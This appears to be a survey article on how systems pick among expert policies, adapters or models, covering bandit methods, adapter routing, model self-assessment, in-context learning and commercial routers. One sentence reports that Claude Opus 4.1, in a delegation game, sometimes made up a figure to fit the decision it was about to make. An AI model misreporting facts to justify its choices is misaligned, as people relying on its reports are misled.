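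The second experiment tests how much the choice of signal matters. Over repeated calls, a bank's telephone service has to find out which of 20 language models suits a caller. The service learned fastest when it observed the caller's changing state during the call (frustrated, annoyed, angry), more slowly from intermediate rewards, and slowest from whether the call succeeded, but it eventually found the right model with all three signals. This order was expected, because Rosman and colleagues designed the simulation to make some signals more informative than others.

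In the largest experiment, poachers may be at any of 68 locations in a wildlife reserve. For each location, the library contains a policy that flies a drone there. A drone over an ordinary location detects poachers up to three cells away, while one over any of four hilltops gives a weaker indication of poachers up to 15 cells away. Like checking the status light, one flight over a hilltop provides evidence about many locations at once.

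Three of the six rules settled on a location after about 15 flights, roughly a quarter of the 68 needed to try every policy, and expected improvement was the fastest. Two rules hadn't settled after 50 flights, including one that chose a policy at random 30% of the time. These comparisons are averaged over only ten random tasks, and results varied widely between them, so the ranking of the rules is less certain than the overall saving.

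Over 50 further tasks, expected improvement also beat UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that treats the policies as unrelated. UCB1 received each policy's average performance in advance, so it didn't have to try all 68 first. It still learned more slowly because each flight updated its estimate for only one policy. Rosman and colleagues point out that their method had an advantage because it also had the records that relate policies to types. With 68 policies and 68 types, producing those records takes 4,624 simulated flights for a single run of each combination.

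### When many experts choose among a few actions

Experts can also be related because they choose from the same short list of actions. Suppose 1,000 triage policies each read a customer's message and pick one of four responses. When the support desk tries one, it learns something about every policy that would have picked that response.

Jamieson explains how to use such data. The desk picks one of the four responses at random for each message. To estimate a policy's success rate, it gives each trial a score of zero if the policy would have picked a different response. If the policy would have picked the same one, it multiplies the result by four, to make up for the three quarters of trials that it couldn't use. The average of these scores is correct on average for every policy. For K actions, the number of trials that is enough to estimate all N policies to within ε is

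4K · ln(2N/δ) / ε²

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 17,000 trials, compared with 530,000 for testing the 1,000 policies separately. As with the halving algorithm, this doesn't save computation, because every policy still has to process every message.

Logarithmic growth in N is also the best possible result when the aim is to do well during the search. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with using the best expert from the start. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, prove that over T trials, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to

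√(T · K · ln(N/K))

The proof divides the experts into about K/2 groups, each with its own two actions, and places one slightly better expert in one group. Trials in one group provide no information about the others, so the learner has to search each group separately. Each search takes a number of trials proportional to the logarithm of the group's size. With four actions, going from a thousand experts to a million raises the guaranteed regret by only half.

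Sharma, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Bandits with Stochastic Experts*, consider experts that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. Their example is an advertising agency with a stock of trained models and a new campaign every few weeks, so the best model keeps changing. If model A picks an advertisement 60% of the time for some kind of user and model B picks it 20% of the time, each click that A earns with it counts as a third of a click in the estimate for B. This works only if every model gives every advertisement some minimum probability, because A's results provide no evidence about an advertisement that A never picks.

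The agency first needs samples from each model to learn these probabilities. After that, the guaranteed regret in each campaign does not grow with the campaign's length, though it still grows in proportion to the number of models. For ordinary bandit methods, it grows with the logarithm of the campaign's length. In simulations with film ratings, the method did much better than ordinary bandit algorithms and about as well as one that knew the probabilities from the start.

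An infinite list of experts is manageable if the best one comes early. Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts*, start with a few experts from the top of the list and repeatedly increase both the number they consult and the time they spend on them. If the best expert is in place i, the regret is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

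i · K + √(K · T)

Over a million trials with four actions, the second term is 2,000. The first term stays below that if the best expert is among the first 500 on the list, but it reaches 200,000 if the best expert is 50,000th. Meng and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to order the list, which a router could do.

### When a policy needs time to show its worth

All these methods assume that a short trial gives a fair picture of an expert. That assumption fails when the environment reacts to what the expert does. Daniela Pucci de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo showed in the early 2000s how standard methods for following experts go wrong in such environments. Their main example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect.

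Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The opponent copies whatever the player did in the previous round. One expert always cooperates and the other always defects. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the opponent does. A method that judges experts one round at a time will therefore learn to defect and end up earning 1 point per round.

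Longer trials reverse the ranking. Suppose the learner switches experts after each trial, so the cooperator always starts against an opponent about to defect, and the defector against one about to cooperate. In a trial of n rounds, the cooperator earns 3(n − 1) points and the defector n + 4. The defector earns more in trials of up to three rounds, and the cooperator earns more in longer ones. In a ten-round trial, the cooperator earns 27 points and the defector 14.

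De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm follows one expert for many rounds before judging it, and lengthens these phases over time. In the long run it does as well as the best expert, provided the environment eventually recovers from earlier actions. There may be few phases, but each can be long, and it may be unclear in advance how long they need to be. Bayesian Policy Reuse avoids part of this problem by running each policy for a whole episode, but it assumes that every episode starts afresh.

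### When the true task is not in the library

The golfer's update put nearly all the probability on the 170-yard hole it had practised on, although the actual hole was 179 yards. This mistake was harmless because the same club was best for both. The probabilities of the known types always add up to one, so the update can't assign any probability to a hole being a new type.

The same thing would happen at the help desk if the customer owned a new machine, Z, on which adapter A fixes 70% of the faults. The log odds of X over Y would then rise by an average of 0.7 · ln 3 − 0.3 · ln 7 ≈ 0.19 per trial, and after about 25 trials the desk would be 99% sure that the machine is X. If A fixed only 60% of the faults, the odds would slowly drift towards Y. The dividing line is 64%, and on either side of it, more data makes the desk more confident in a wrong answer. Jamieson notes a similar limit for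 methods that fit a model of rewards: if the true rewards lie outside the family of models considered, the error may never disappear, however much data is collected.

The usual remedy is to add a third hypothesis, "none of the known machines", under which A's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Suppose the three hypotheses start out equally likely and A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. The new hypothesis then has a probability of 84%, and X has 16%. After 28 successes in 40 trials, the new hypothesis is about 83 times as likely as X. Recognising an unknown task can therefore take several times as many trials as telling two known ones apart. Knowing that the task is unknown also doesn't provide an expert for it, so the desk still has to search its pool as if the adapters were unrelated, or train a new adapter.

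Rosman and colleagues assume that the offline phase is long enough to include the necessary types. They tested smaller libraries, with tasks drawn from all 68 locations, and found that a larger library or more trials reduced regret. But they measure regret against the best policy in the library, so an agent can have zero regret and still do badly if every policy it has is poor for the task.

A library can work for a situation that nobody prepared for. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues simulated an undamaged six-legged robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. They then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. The robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its actual speed, and corrected the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until it found a gait nearly as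 fast as the best remaining prediction. It found a working gait in under two minutes for each of five kinds of damage, without diagnosing what was wrong.

The robot never had to match the damage to a known type. It used the map only as a first guess about each gait and corrected it with the measured speeds, so a wrong prediction used up a trial or two but didn't lead to a false conclusion. The approach still depends on how varied the library is. Some of the 13,000 gaits put little weight on the missing leg, and if none had, more trials wouldn't have helped.

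## How can one general model choose its own expert?

A general model can contain its experts as adapters or similar small sets of weights, send the query to another model, or adapt to the task without separate experts. Each design needs a way to infer the latent task, and in most of them the general model does this itself.

### Choosing an adapter through a task

Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, offers more than 2,300 adapters for the language model Llama 2 7B alone, according to Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*. The paper's system, LoRAuter, doesn't need the adapters' training data, because it matches queries to tasks and tasks to adapters. Engineers prepare it once:

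1. They collect a set of tasks, each with up to 200 graded examples.
2. For each task, they test the adapters on these examples and record the best one. To save runs, they drop weak adapters early and test the others on more examples.
3. They average the embeddings of a few example queries to get one embedding for the task.

When a new query arrives, a text encoder compares its embedding with every task's embedding. The system takes the three most similar tasks and turns their similarities into weights with a softmax. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the softmax first divides them by 0.1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The base model then runs with the three tasks' adapters at once. An adapted layer with input x returns

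h = Wx + w₁ΔW₁x + w₂ΔW₂x + w₃ΔW₃x

where W holds the base model's own weights, ΔWᵢ is the change that adapter i makes to them, and wᵢ is the adapter's weight.

The work per query grows with the number of tasks, not the number of adapters. With 48 tasks and 1,567 adapters, the system makes 48 comparisons per query. Preparation takes much more computation, since testing every adapter on every example could take 48 × 1,567 × 200 runs, or about 15 million. Dropping weak adapters early more than halved the number of runs needed for a nearly optimal choice.

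Dhasade and colleagues tested the system on 48 language tasks. They divided its score on each task by the score of the adapter trained for that task, which is what a lookup with the true task label would use:

| What the system has for the query's task | Llama 2 7B, % | Llama 2 13B, % |
|---|---|---|
| The task's adapter and its examples | 101.2 | 98.8 |
| Only its examples | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Neither | 88.4 | 86.8 |

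When the pool covers the task, the missing label barely lowers the score. Blending in adapters for related tasks may even help slightly, although with 50 test queries per task, a one-point difference means little. When the task is new, the lack of a suitable adapter lowers the score more than the difficulty of recognising the task does. On the smaller model, losing the adapter lowers the score by 8.5 points, and losing the examples as well lowers it by another 4.3.

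Blending matters most for new tasks, where using only the adapter of the most similar task lowers the smaller model's score from 88.4% to 81.8%. With 1,567 public adapters in place of the 48 purpose-built ones, the smaller model still reached 85.7% on new tasks. The method doesn't need the names of the 48 tasks either, since clusters of unlabelled examples worked about as well. That comparison uses the best number of clusters for each setting, which slightly inflates the clusters' results.

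### Reading the query twice

In *Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025), the general model processes the query twice, first to identify the skill the query requires and then to answer with adjusted weights. LoRAuter instead uses a separate text encoder to choose the expert.

The experts here are even smaller than adapters. Any weight matrix W is a sum of simple components, each with a strength σᵢ:

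W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An expert is a list of multipliers zᵢ that replace each σᵢ with zᵢσᵢ. A multiplier of 1.2 strengthens a component by 20%, and a multiplier of 1 leaves it unchanged. For Llama 3 8B, one expert takes 0.58 million numbers, compared with 35 million for an ordinary adapter on the same parts of the network. Sun and colleagues trained three experts by reinforcement learning, on school mathematics, programming and easy science questions. They then compared three ways to use the first pass:

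- **Prompt.** The model puts the query into one of the experts' categories or into "others", which leaves the base weights unchanged.
- **Classifier.** The model does the same with an extra expert loaded, one trained only to classify queries.
- **Search.** An optimiser tries blends of the three experts on a few graded examples of the new task and keeps the best blend for all later queries of that task.

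None of the test sets below was used in training. MATH contains competition problems, HumanEval programming problems and ARC-Challenge hard science questions.

| Model and method | MATH, % | HumanEval, % | ARC-Challenge, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no expert | 24.5 | 61.0 | 80.6 |
| Prompt | 25.2 | 61.6 | 81.7 |
| Classifier | 25.2 | 62.8 | 81.4 |
| Search | 25.5 | 63.0 | 82.6 |
| Mistral 7B, no expert | 13.0 | 43.3 | 71.8 |
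| Prompt | 11.9 | 43.9 | 72.4 |
| Classifier | 11.6 | 43.9 | 74.8 |
| Search | 13.4 | 47.4 | 75.5 |

Search did best throughout, but it isn't really a solution when nobody names the task. It needs graded examples and a way to tell which later queries belong to the same task, so in effect it uses a task label. The two methods that work from a single query gained much less. Their gains on HumanEval amount to one to three of its 164 problems.

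With Mistral on MATH, the classifier identified topics more accurately than the prompt did, but both methods scored below the model with no expert. The model may have recognised the subject correctly and still loaded the wrong expert, since the search gave the school mathematics expert the smallest weight of the three for MATH in both models. Sun and colleagues think competition problems depend more on logical reasoning, which the science questions may train better.

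The first pass takes less time than the second because the model only has to name a category. With the prompt method on Llama 3 8B, the first pass added 13% to the answering time on MATH, 19% on HumanEval, and 47% on ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single letter.

### Letting the model name an expert

A general model can also choose an expert through its ordinary output. *An Expert is Worth One Token* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds one new token to the model's vocabulary for each of six experts. At every step, the model scores all the words and expert tokens together. If an expert token scores highest, the general model stops and that expert writes the rest of the answer. The calculation is the same as in a mixture-of-experts gate, except that the experts are whole models.

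To train the tokens, the system selects queries on which an expert predicts the reference answer much better than the general model does. It then trains the general model to produce that expert's token after such queries. This requires no task labels, and 100 queries per expert were enough. Training changes only about 24,600 parameters, all in the new tokens.

The test covered six subjects, including astronomy, prehistory and international law, with one fine-tuned expert for each:

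| Method | Right expert chosen, % | Answers right, % |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | | 60.7 |
| General model chooses by following written instructions | 67.1 | 67.9 |
| Expert tokens | 82.1 | 73.5 |
| Right subject's expert every time | 100 | 78.4 |

The tokens recovered 72% of the possible gain, while the written instructions recovered 40%. With instructions, the model sent only 18% of the astronomy questions to the astronomy expert. The pool was easy for any router because each expert was trained on exactly one of the six test subjects.

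When experts are chosen by written descriptions, a new expert needs no training, only a sentence about what it does. Wijaya and Cheung (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Experts in Large Vision-Language Models*, use such descriptions to choose among vision programs that read text, detect objects, outline regions or parse charts. The language model receives the question, a coarse version of the image and a short description of each program. It outputs the option letters of the programs to run, then receives their findings as short statements.

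Adding the programs raised the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from 64.3% to 70.4%. Organising the findings into a step-by-step draft raised it further, to 75.7%. The average response time rose from 3.1 to 13.4 seconds. These results show that the programs help, but not that the model chose well among them, because there is no comparison with choosing at random or running them all. Choosing by description is also easier here than it would be among language models, because "reads text in images" is a precise account of what a program can do, while "good at law" gives little indication of which legal questions a language model will get right.

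### Can models judge competence?

Choosing by description works only if the model can tell what it and the others can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident on average, but most tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although the Claude models improved from version to version.

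Overconfidence matters less for a router than an inability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. If a model's estimates are always 20 points too high, an engineer can subtract 20. But the correction differs between models. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that on one benchmark of terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Suppose the small model estimates a 70% chance of success on some query and GLM-5.2 estimates 60%. A router that compares these raw estimates picks the small model, but subtracting each model's average error gives 32% for the small model and 47% for GLM-5.2.

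Experience helps some models. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine jobs, chosen so that a model could do half of them. The model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the offers and made a profit, while GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. Sonnet became more cautious but did not get better at telling which jobs it could do.

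A model also has to act on its doubts in the right cases. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let nine open models reason about a question, then added a sentence to the end of the reasoning that expressed either confidence or doubt in the answer. The model could then answer or call a tool for help. Doubt raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with confidence. But the changed decisions suited the model's actual ability only two percentage points more often than if the questions had been picked at random. So a reliable outside estimate of confidence could probably steer these models well, but they do little to check it against what they can do.

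Judging other models seems to be at least as hard. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionBench*, gave each of eleven models a set of long tasks and the option of passing parts of them to the other ten. They counted how often a model picked the peer with the best record on the skill involved:

| Information about the peers | Best peer chosen, % |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2 |
| Developers' claims and public rankings, in the prompt | 7.5 |
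| Summaries by two judge models, in the prompt | 15.5 |
| Measured success rates, in the prompt | 20.8 |
| Measured success rates, only on request | 29.5 |

A random choice among ten peers would pick the best one about 10% of the time. Peers' measured results helped models choose, and helped more when the model had to ask for them. However, the result for models that had to ask comes from only 122 delegations, and the best peer is hard to identify reliably because some of the success rates are based on about a dozen tasks. Some models also favoured peers from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose them 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose them less often than chance.

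Choosing better peers didn't improve the final results, which were practically the same under all five conditions. Models delegated too rarely for the choice of peer to matter much, at most 0.41 times per task on average. Gao and colleagues estimate that ideal delegation would raise success by 15 to 31 points, but the estimate assumes that the model hands the whole task to the peer with the best record and loses nothing in the handover.

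Two other studies cast doubt on self-assessment as a basis for routing. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, predicted its success comparatively poorly. Results also varied widely between tasks on the same data, so subject expertise didn't explain them. In a delegation game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 tracked a teammate's 40% accuracy reasonably well, but it sometimes made up a different figure, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make.

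### Inferring the task from the context

A general model may not need separate experts if the same weights can behave differently for different tasks. If a prompt ends with "2 → 4, 3 → 6, 5 →", most language models will continue with 10, although nobody has mentioned doubling. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model's weights stay fixed and only the context changes.

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained it as Bayesian inference. Training text comes from many sources, each with its own latent task θ, and a model that predicts such text well has to work out which task it is looking at. Its prediction y is then an average over tasks:

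P(y | prompt) = Σ_θ P(y | prompt, θ) · P(θ | prompt)

In the example, 2 → 4 fits both doubling and squaring, so it leaves their odds at 1 to 1. Suppose 3 → 6 has a probability of 95% under doubling and 1% under squaring, where it would be an error. The odds are then 95 to 1 in favor of doubling, and the model gives the answer 10 a probability of about 94%. Bayesian Policy Reuse makes the same update after each trial.

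Xie and colleagues proved that, for artificial text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, such a predictor approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows. A prompt made of separate examples doesn't look like normal text, and the jumps between examples could mislead the model, so the proof requires each example to provide more evidence about the task than the jump removes. Small networks trained on this artificial text learned in context, and longer examples helped. They failed when the training text contained only one task, or when the prompt's task was absent from training.

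Yu Bai and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can also choose between whole algorithms, and they constructed weights that do this in two ways. In the first, the network runs several algorithms on some of the examples, checks each on the remaining examples, and uses the one with the lowest error. In the second, it tests the examples first, for instance to see whether the answers are all 0 or 1, and then runs only the algorithm that suits them. Either way, the network chooses its expert, here an algorithm, and applies it in a single pass. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, but small transformers trained on two kinds of problem came close to the best algorithm for each.

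Later tests support parts of this picture. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of linear regression tasks. With few tasks, the networks acted like a Bayesian who believes that only the training tasks exist, and they failed on new ones. With enough tasks, they solved new ones about as well as ridge regression, a standard method that doesn't need a list of known tasks. The same year, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues found that transformers chose almost optimally between families of functions seen in training but did poorly on functions that combined two families.

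Large language models fit the theory less well. When a Bayesian predictor generates further examples from its own predictions, its forecast shouldn't drift on average. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested several language models in 2024 and found that their forecasts did drift. Bayesian inference therefore seems a useful description of how a model identifies a familiar task, but not an exact account of what it computes. The theory also assumes several examples, while users of the text box usually supply a single query, so the model has to infer the task from the query's wording and format.

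### Imitating people who don't know the task

Robots can learn to infer a task as they go, but ordinary training may discourage it. Many robot policies learn by imitating people who know exactly what the task is. Someone who can see a whole maze walks straight to the exit, so the recordings never show how to find an exit. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, therefore hid part of the task from the demonstrators. (The "experts" in the title are these people, not members of a pool.)

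In the maze game, blindfolded demonstrators saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore. They averaged about 52 steps, compared with 29 for people who saw everything. The recordings of both groups contained the full view, so the network received the same kind of input from each, and only the behaviour differed. The network had a memory, which it needed to copy a search that depends on what has already been tried.

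The theoretical argument concerns how much the demonstrator's actions depend on the particular task. Let I be the information about the task that the demonstrator uses, and m the number of different tasks demonstrated. Zisselman and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and the part of the bound that concerns new tasks is proportional to

√(I/m)

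Cutting I to a quarter therefore helps this part as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. For example, much the same search method works in 200 mazes even though each has a different shortest path. The bound also includes a penalty for a blindfolded demonstrator's mistakes, but this penalty is small or zero if exploring still solves the task.

Training on ordinary demonstrations and training on blindfolded ones worked about equally well on the 200 practice levels of the maze game. On new levels, the policy trained on blindfolded demonstrations kept improving as training went on, while the other policy got slightly worse. In a further test, a policy trained on 4,600 ordinary demonstrations still did worse on new levels than one trained on 2,000 blindfolded ones.

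A real robot arm gave the clearest results. It had to push a peg into a hole of the same shape, and the blindfold masked the hole in the demonstrator's camera view. In one experiment, the robot trained on a square and a star and then had to insert two new shapes. Some demonstrators saw random noise over the whole picture instead of a mask:

| Demonstrator's view | Square, % | Star, % | Plus (new), % | Ellipse (new), % |
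|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Light noise | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Medium noise | 92 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Heavy noise | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole masked | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

Hiding the hole raised success on the new shapes from about one attempt in five to nearly all of them. Under heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot copied their poor performance. What to hide also differs from one domain to another, and there is no general rule yet for choosing it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the robot either, because it assumes a finite set of actions, while the arm moves continuously. Still, an improvement this large on a real machine is good evidence for the basic idea that once a policy has learned to feel for the hole, it doesn't need to be told the shape.

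### What commercial assistants do

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a system, released in August 2025, in which a separate router chose between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. The router considered the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. Most of these criteria concern how much thinking a query needs rather than its subject. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness. It planned to merge the two models into one "in the near future".

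According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the router raised the share of users using reasoning from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. But on December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and the cheap Go plan, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports. These users then got the fast model unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. OpenAI said they preferred the standard chat, though the change presumably also saved money. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

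The merger into one model hadn't reached ChatGPT by May 2026, when OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* still listed GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking separately. According to a later announcement, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free and Go users, who also got a "Think" button for harder questions. Paying users got a new slider with GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement also mentions one version of Sol for everyday chat and another for Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming. Users who open Codex therefore supply a task label, even if they don't realize it.

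Anthropic and Google have moved more of the decision into the model. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as a single model that could answer at once or reason first, and the user chose which. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 added a mode in which the model sets how much it reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from spring 2025, also adjusts how much it thinks to the apparent difficulty of the prompt, and developers can cap the amount. Even when the model sets its own effort, the user or developer still chooses which model to use.

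## Is one general model better than specialists with a router?

A company could send every query to the strongest general model it can buy instead of routing. Whether that is better depends on whether the company wants the most correct answers, the lowest bill, or control over which model handles each query. A design that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

The case for one model rests on four premises:

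1. Tasks share structure, so training on all of them together helps with each.
2. Recognising what a query needs takes much of the knowledge needed to answer it, so a good router is already most of the way to being a good general model.
3. Real queries mix tasks, so no single specialist suits them.
4. One model costs less to maintain than many.

### Do tasks share enough structure?

Training takes less compute when tasks share structure. Suppose general training takes 1,000 units of compute and adapting the result to one task takes one unit. A hundred tasks then take 1,100 units, while training a separate model from scratch for each would take about 100,000. This saving doesn't by itself favour a single model, because the result could still be a hundred separately adapted copies. Joint training would also have to leave the finished skills at least as good as those of the separate copies.

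Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this on simulated robot arms. They started with a general policy that succeeded about 30% of the time and let it practise on 1 to 144 tasks. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular room. The most successful method trained a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out, and adjusted the policy towards actions the critic rated highly.

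On the practised tasks, policies trained on a single task did slightly better on average than policies trained on many. This is weak evidence because the single-task average in the main comparison covers only two tasks, one with a box and one with a spatula. The gap looked larger on a second benchmark, LIBERO, whose tasks differ more from each other. But joint training needed much less computation. In a version where the critic only picked the best of 32 candidate actions, 16 separate runs took 2.9 times as many training steps as one joint run over the same 16 tasks, for about the same improvement.

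Joint training helped most clearly on tasks the robot hadn't practised. Practising one task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, while practising many raised its success by up to 58 percentage points in unfamiliar rooms and up to 39 points with unfamiliar objects. The gains depended on how similar the new objects were to the practised ones, though. Practice with spatulas seemed to help with knives and forks, but the jointly trained policy became much worse at picking up wine bottles than it had been before any practice. Training on one object in 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects. On LIBERO, practising more tasks reduced forgetting but didn't improve performance on new tasks.

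In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained specialist policies to guide the search for a collision-free controller in a software benchmark for air traffic control. They trained each policy on one setting, with two or three planes and one to three altitude levels, and tested it on all 225 combinations of up to 15 planes and 15 levels. Each policy worked only in a narrow band around its training setting. Mixing the recommendations of several policies solved more cases than any single policy did, and most of the gain came from the first two or three.

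That result supports mixing specialists over relying on one of them, but the study didn't include a general model, meaning one policy trained on all six settings together. Both studies also gave the system a task label, which was a written command for the robot and the numbers of planes and levels for the controller, so neither shows whether one model would infer an unnamed task better than a router would.

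### Does recognising a task take the skill to do it?

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) describes a 1980 psychology study that bears on this premise. People read a story about a general who divides his army and attacks a fortress from several sides at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is similar, with several weak rays meeting at the tumour. When nobody said the story was relevant, 3 of 15 people found this solution. When the researchers told people to use the story, 76% in one experiment and everyone in another solved the problem at least partly.

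The hint worked like a task label, because people had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice that it applied. Kilov concludes that noticing the kind of problem often takes knowledge of the subject, which supports the premise. But the experiment also shows that people can fail to recognise when to use a solution they are able to carry out, so the two skills are at least partly separate.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, published by a company that makes routing software, compares two routers that choose among three Gemini models. One scores a query's complexity by fixed rules, and the other compares queries by meaning. Both saved about 58%, but the router that used meaning got 82 of 90 exact answers right, while the rule-based one got 71. The rule-based router wasn't significantly better than a control that spent the same amount but shuffled the model choices.

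A router needs some understanding of the query, but a small model may have enough for a rough choice. In LiteLLM's *Auto router terminal bench benchmark*, a system with GPT-5.4-mini as its router solved 16 of 21 command-line tasks, the same number as Claude Opus 5 working alone. With an older small model as the router, the system solved 14. The difference is only two tasks, but it is consistent with the router needing to understand the query.

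The premise is more convincing for choices within a subject. Distinguishing a textbook exercise about prime numbers from an unsolved problem requires some knowledge of number theory, and the routing plateau suggests that routers are poor at such distinctions. But the model that recognises the problem doesn't have to solve it. Reading a query usually takes much less computation than writing a long answer, so a strong general model could read every query and pass the easier ones to models that use less computation.

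### What if a query mixes tasks?

Suppose a user pastes in a supply contract, asks what the clause on late delivery means, wants the penalty for a 40-day delay, and asks for a program that calculates it for any delay. The query contains law, arithmetic and code. Suppose that each specialist gets its own kind of work right 95% of the time and the other kinds 70% of the time, while a general model gets 90% on everything. If errors are independent, the chances that all three parts are right are:

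| Who answers | Chance that all three parts are right |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 47% |
| General model | 0.90³ ≈ 73% |
| Three specialists, with perfect handovers | 0.95³ ≈ 86% |

Splitting the query between specialists is the best option if nothing goes wrong in the handovers. With two handovers, the advantage disappears once each has about an 8% chance of spoiling the result, for example because the coding model isn't given the contract's cap on the penalty. The choice between one model and a pool can therefore depend more on how reliable the handovers are than on how good the specialists are.

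Long sessions cause a related problem. A programming agent may begin by listing files and end by changing a live database, and a router that looks only at the latest message could miss how much is at stake. InfoQ reports that practitioners have raised this doubt about Cloudflare's router, which includes stakes among its criteria. More context can help. When LiteLLM let the older small model read the last three user messages instead of one, the router solved 16 tasks instead of 14, but the cost rose by 44%.

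Switching models partway through also wastes stored computation. Providers charge much less for text that a model has already processed and cached. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million new input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, but only $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Suppose a router could move a 100,000-token conversation from Opus to a model that charges a quarter as much for new input and output. Opus can reread the conversation for 2 cents and write a 1,000-token reply for another 2 cents. The other model has to read the whole conversation as new text, which costs 10 cents, and its reply costs half a cent, for a total of 10.5 cents instead of 4. Switching saves money only if the conversation stays with the new model long enough to benefit from that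 model's cache.

Routing and caching can still work together. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* lists savings of 37% to 69% beyond caching alone on five datasets. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes using both on an AI code reviewer, but the 68% is their combined effect, so it doesn't show how much routing contributed.

### Is one model cheaper to maintain?

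Every model in a pool needs testing, monitoring and sometimes its own instructions, and a router's records go out of date when a model changes. Models also change quickly. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 came out a few weeks after Fable 5.1, outperformed it on key benchmarks and cost less. Anthropic says that typical work costs about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. In LiteLLM's command-line test, the router saved 27% compared with Opus 5. A company that simply replaced Opus 5 with its successor might have saved more, without a router to look after. (It could also have added the successor to its pool, after testing it.)

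The savings from routing can be small next to an engineer's salary. LiteLLM reports a production system that saved 51.1%, or $12,249, over four months and 272,876 requests. That is about $3,060 a month, or 4.5 cents per request. If the router needs more than a few days of an engineer's time each month, that time could cancel most of the saving. A company with a hundred times the traffic would save far more with perhaps the same maintenance work.

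The objection to a single model is that it is harder to change safely. If a law changes, a company with specialists can retrain its contract model without touching its code model. With one model, any update may alter its behaviour on every subject, so the company has to repeat all its tests. A single model does have fewer parts to maintain, so which design costs less probably depends on how often the subjects change and how much each test costs.

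### The case for a pool of specialists

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for a pool of models. Six of the ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a routing company, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The paper argues that fixing a weakness in a general model often damages something else, while a specialist handles a narrower range of inputs and is easier to test. In its proposed system, "judges" score many models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias, and a router chooses among the models using those scores and the user's preferences.

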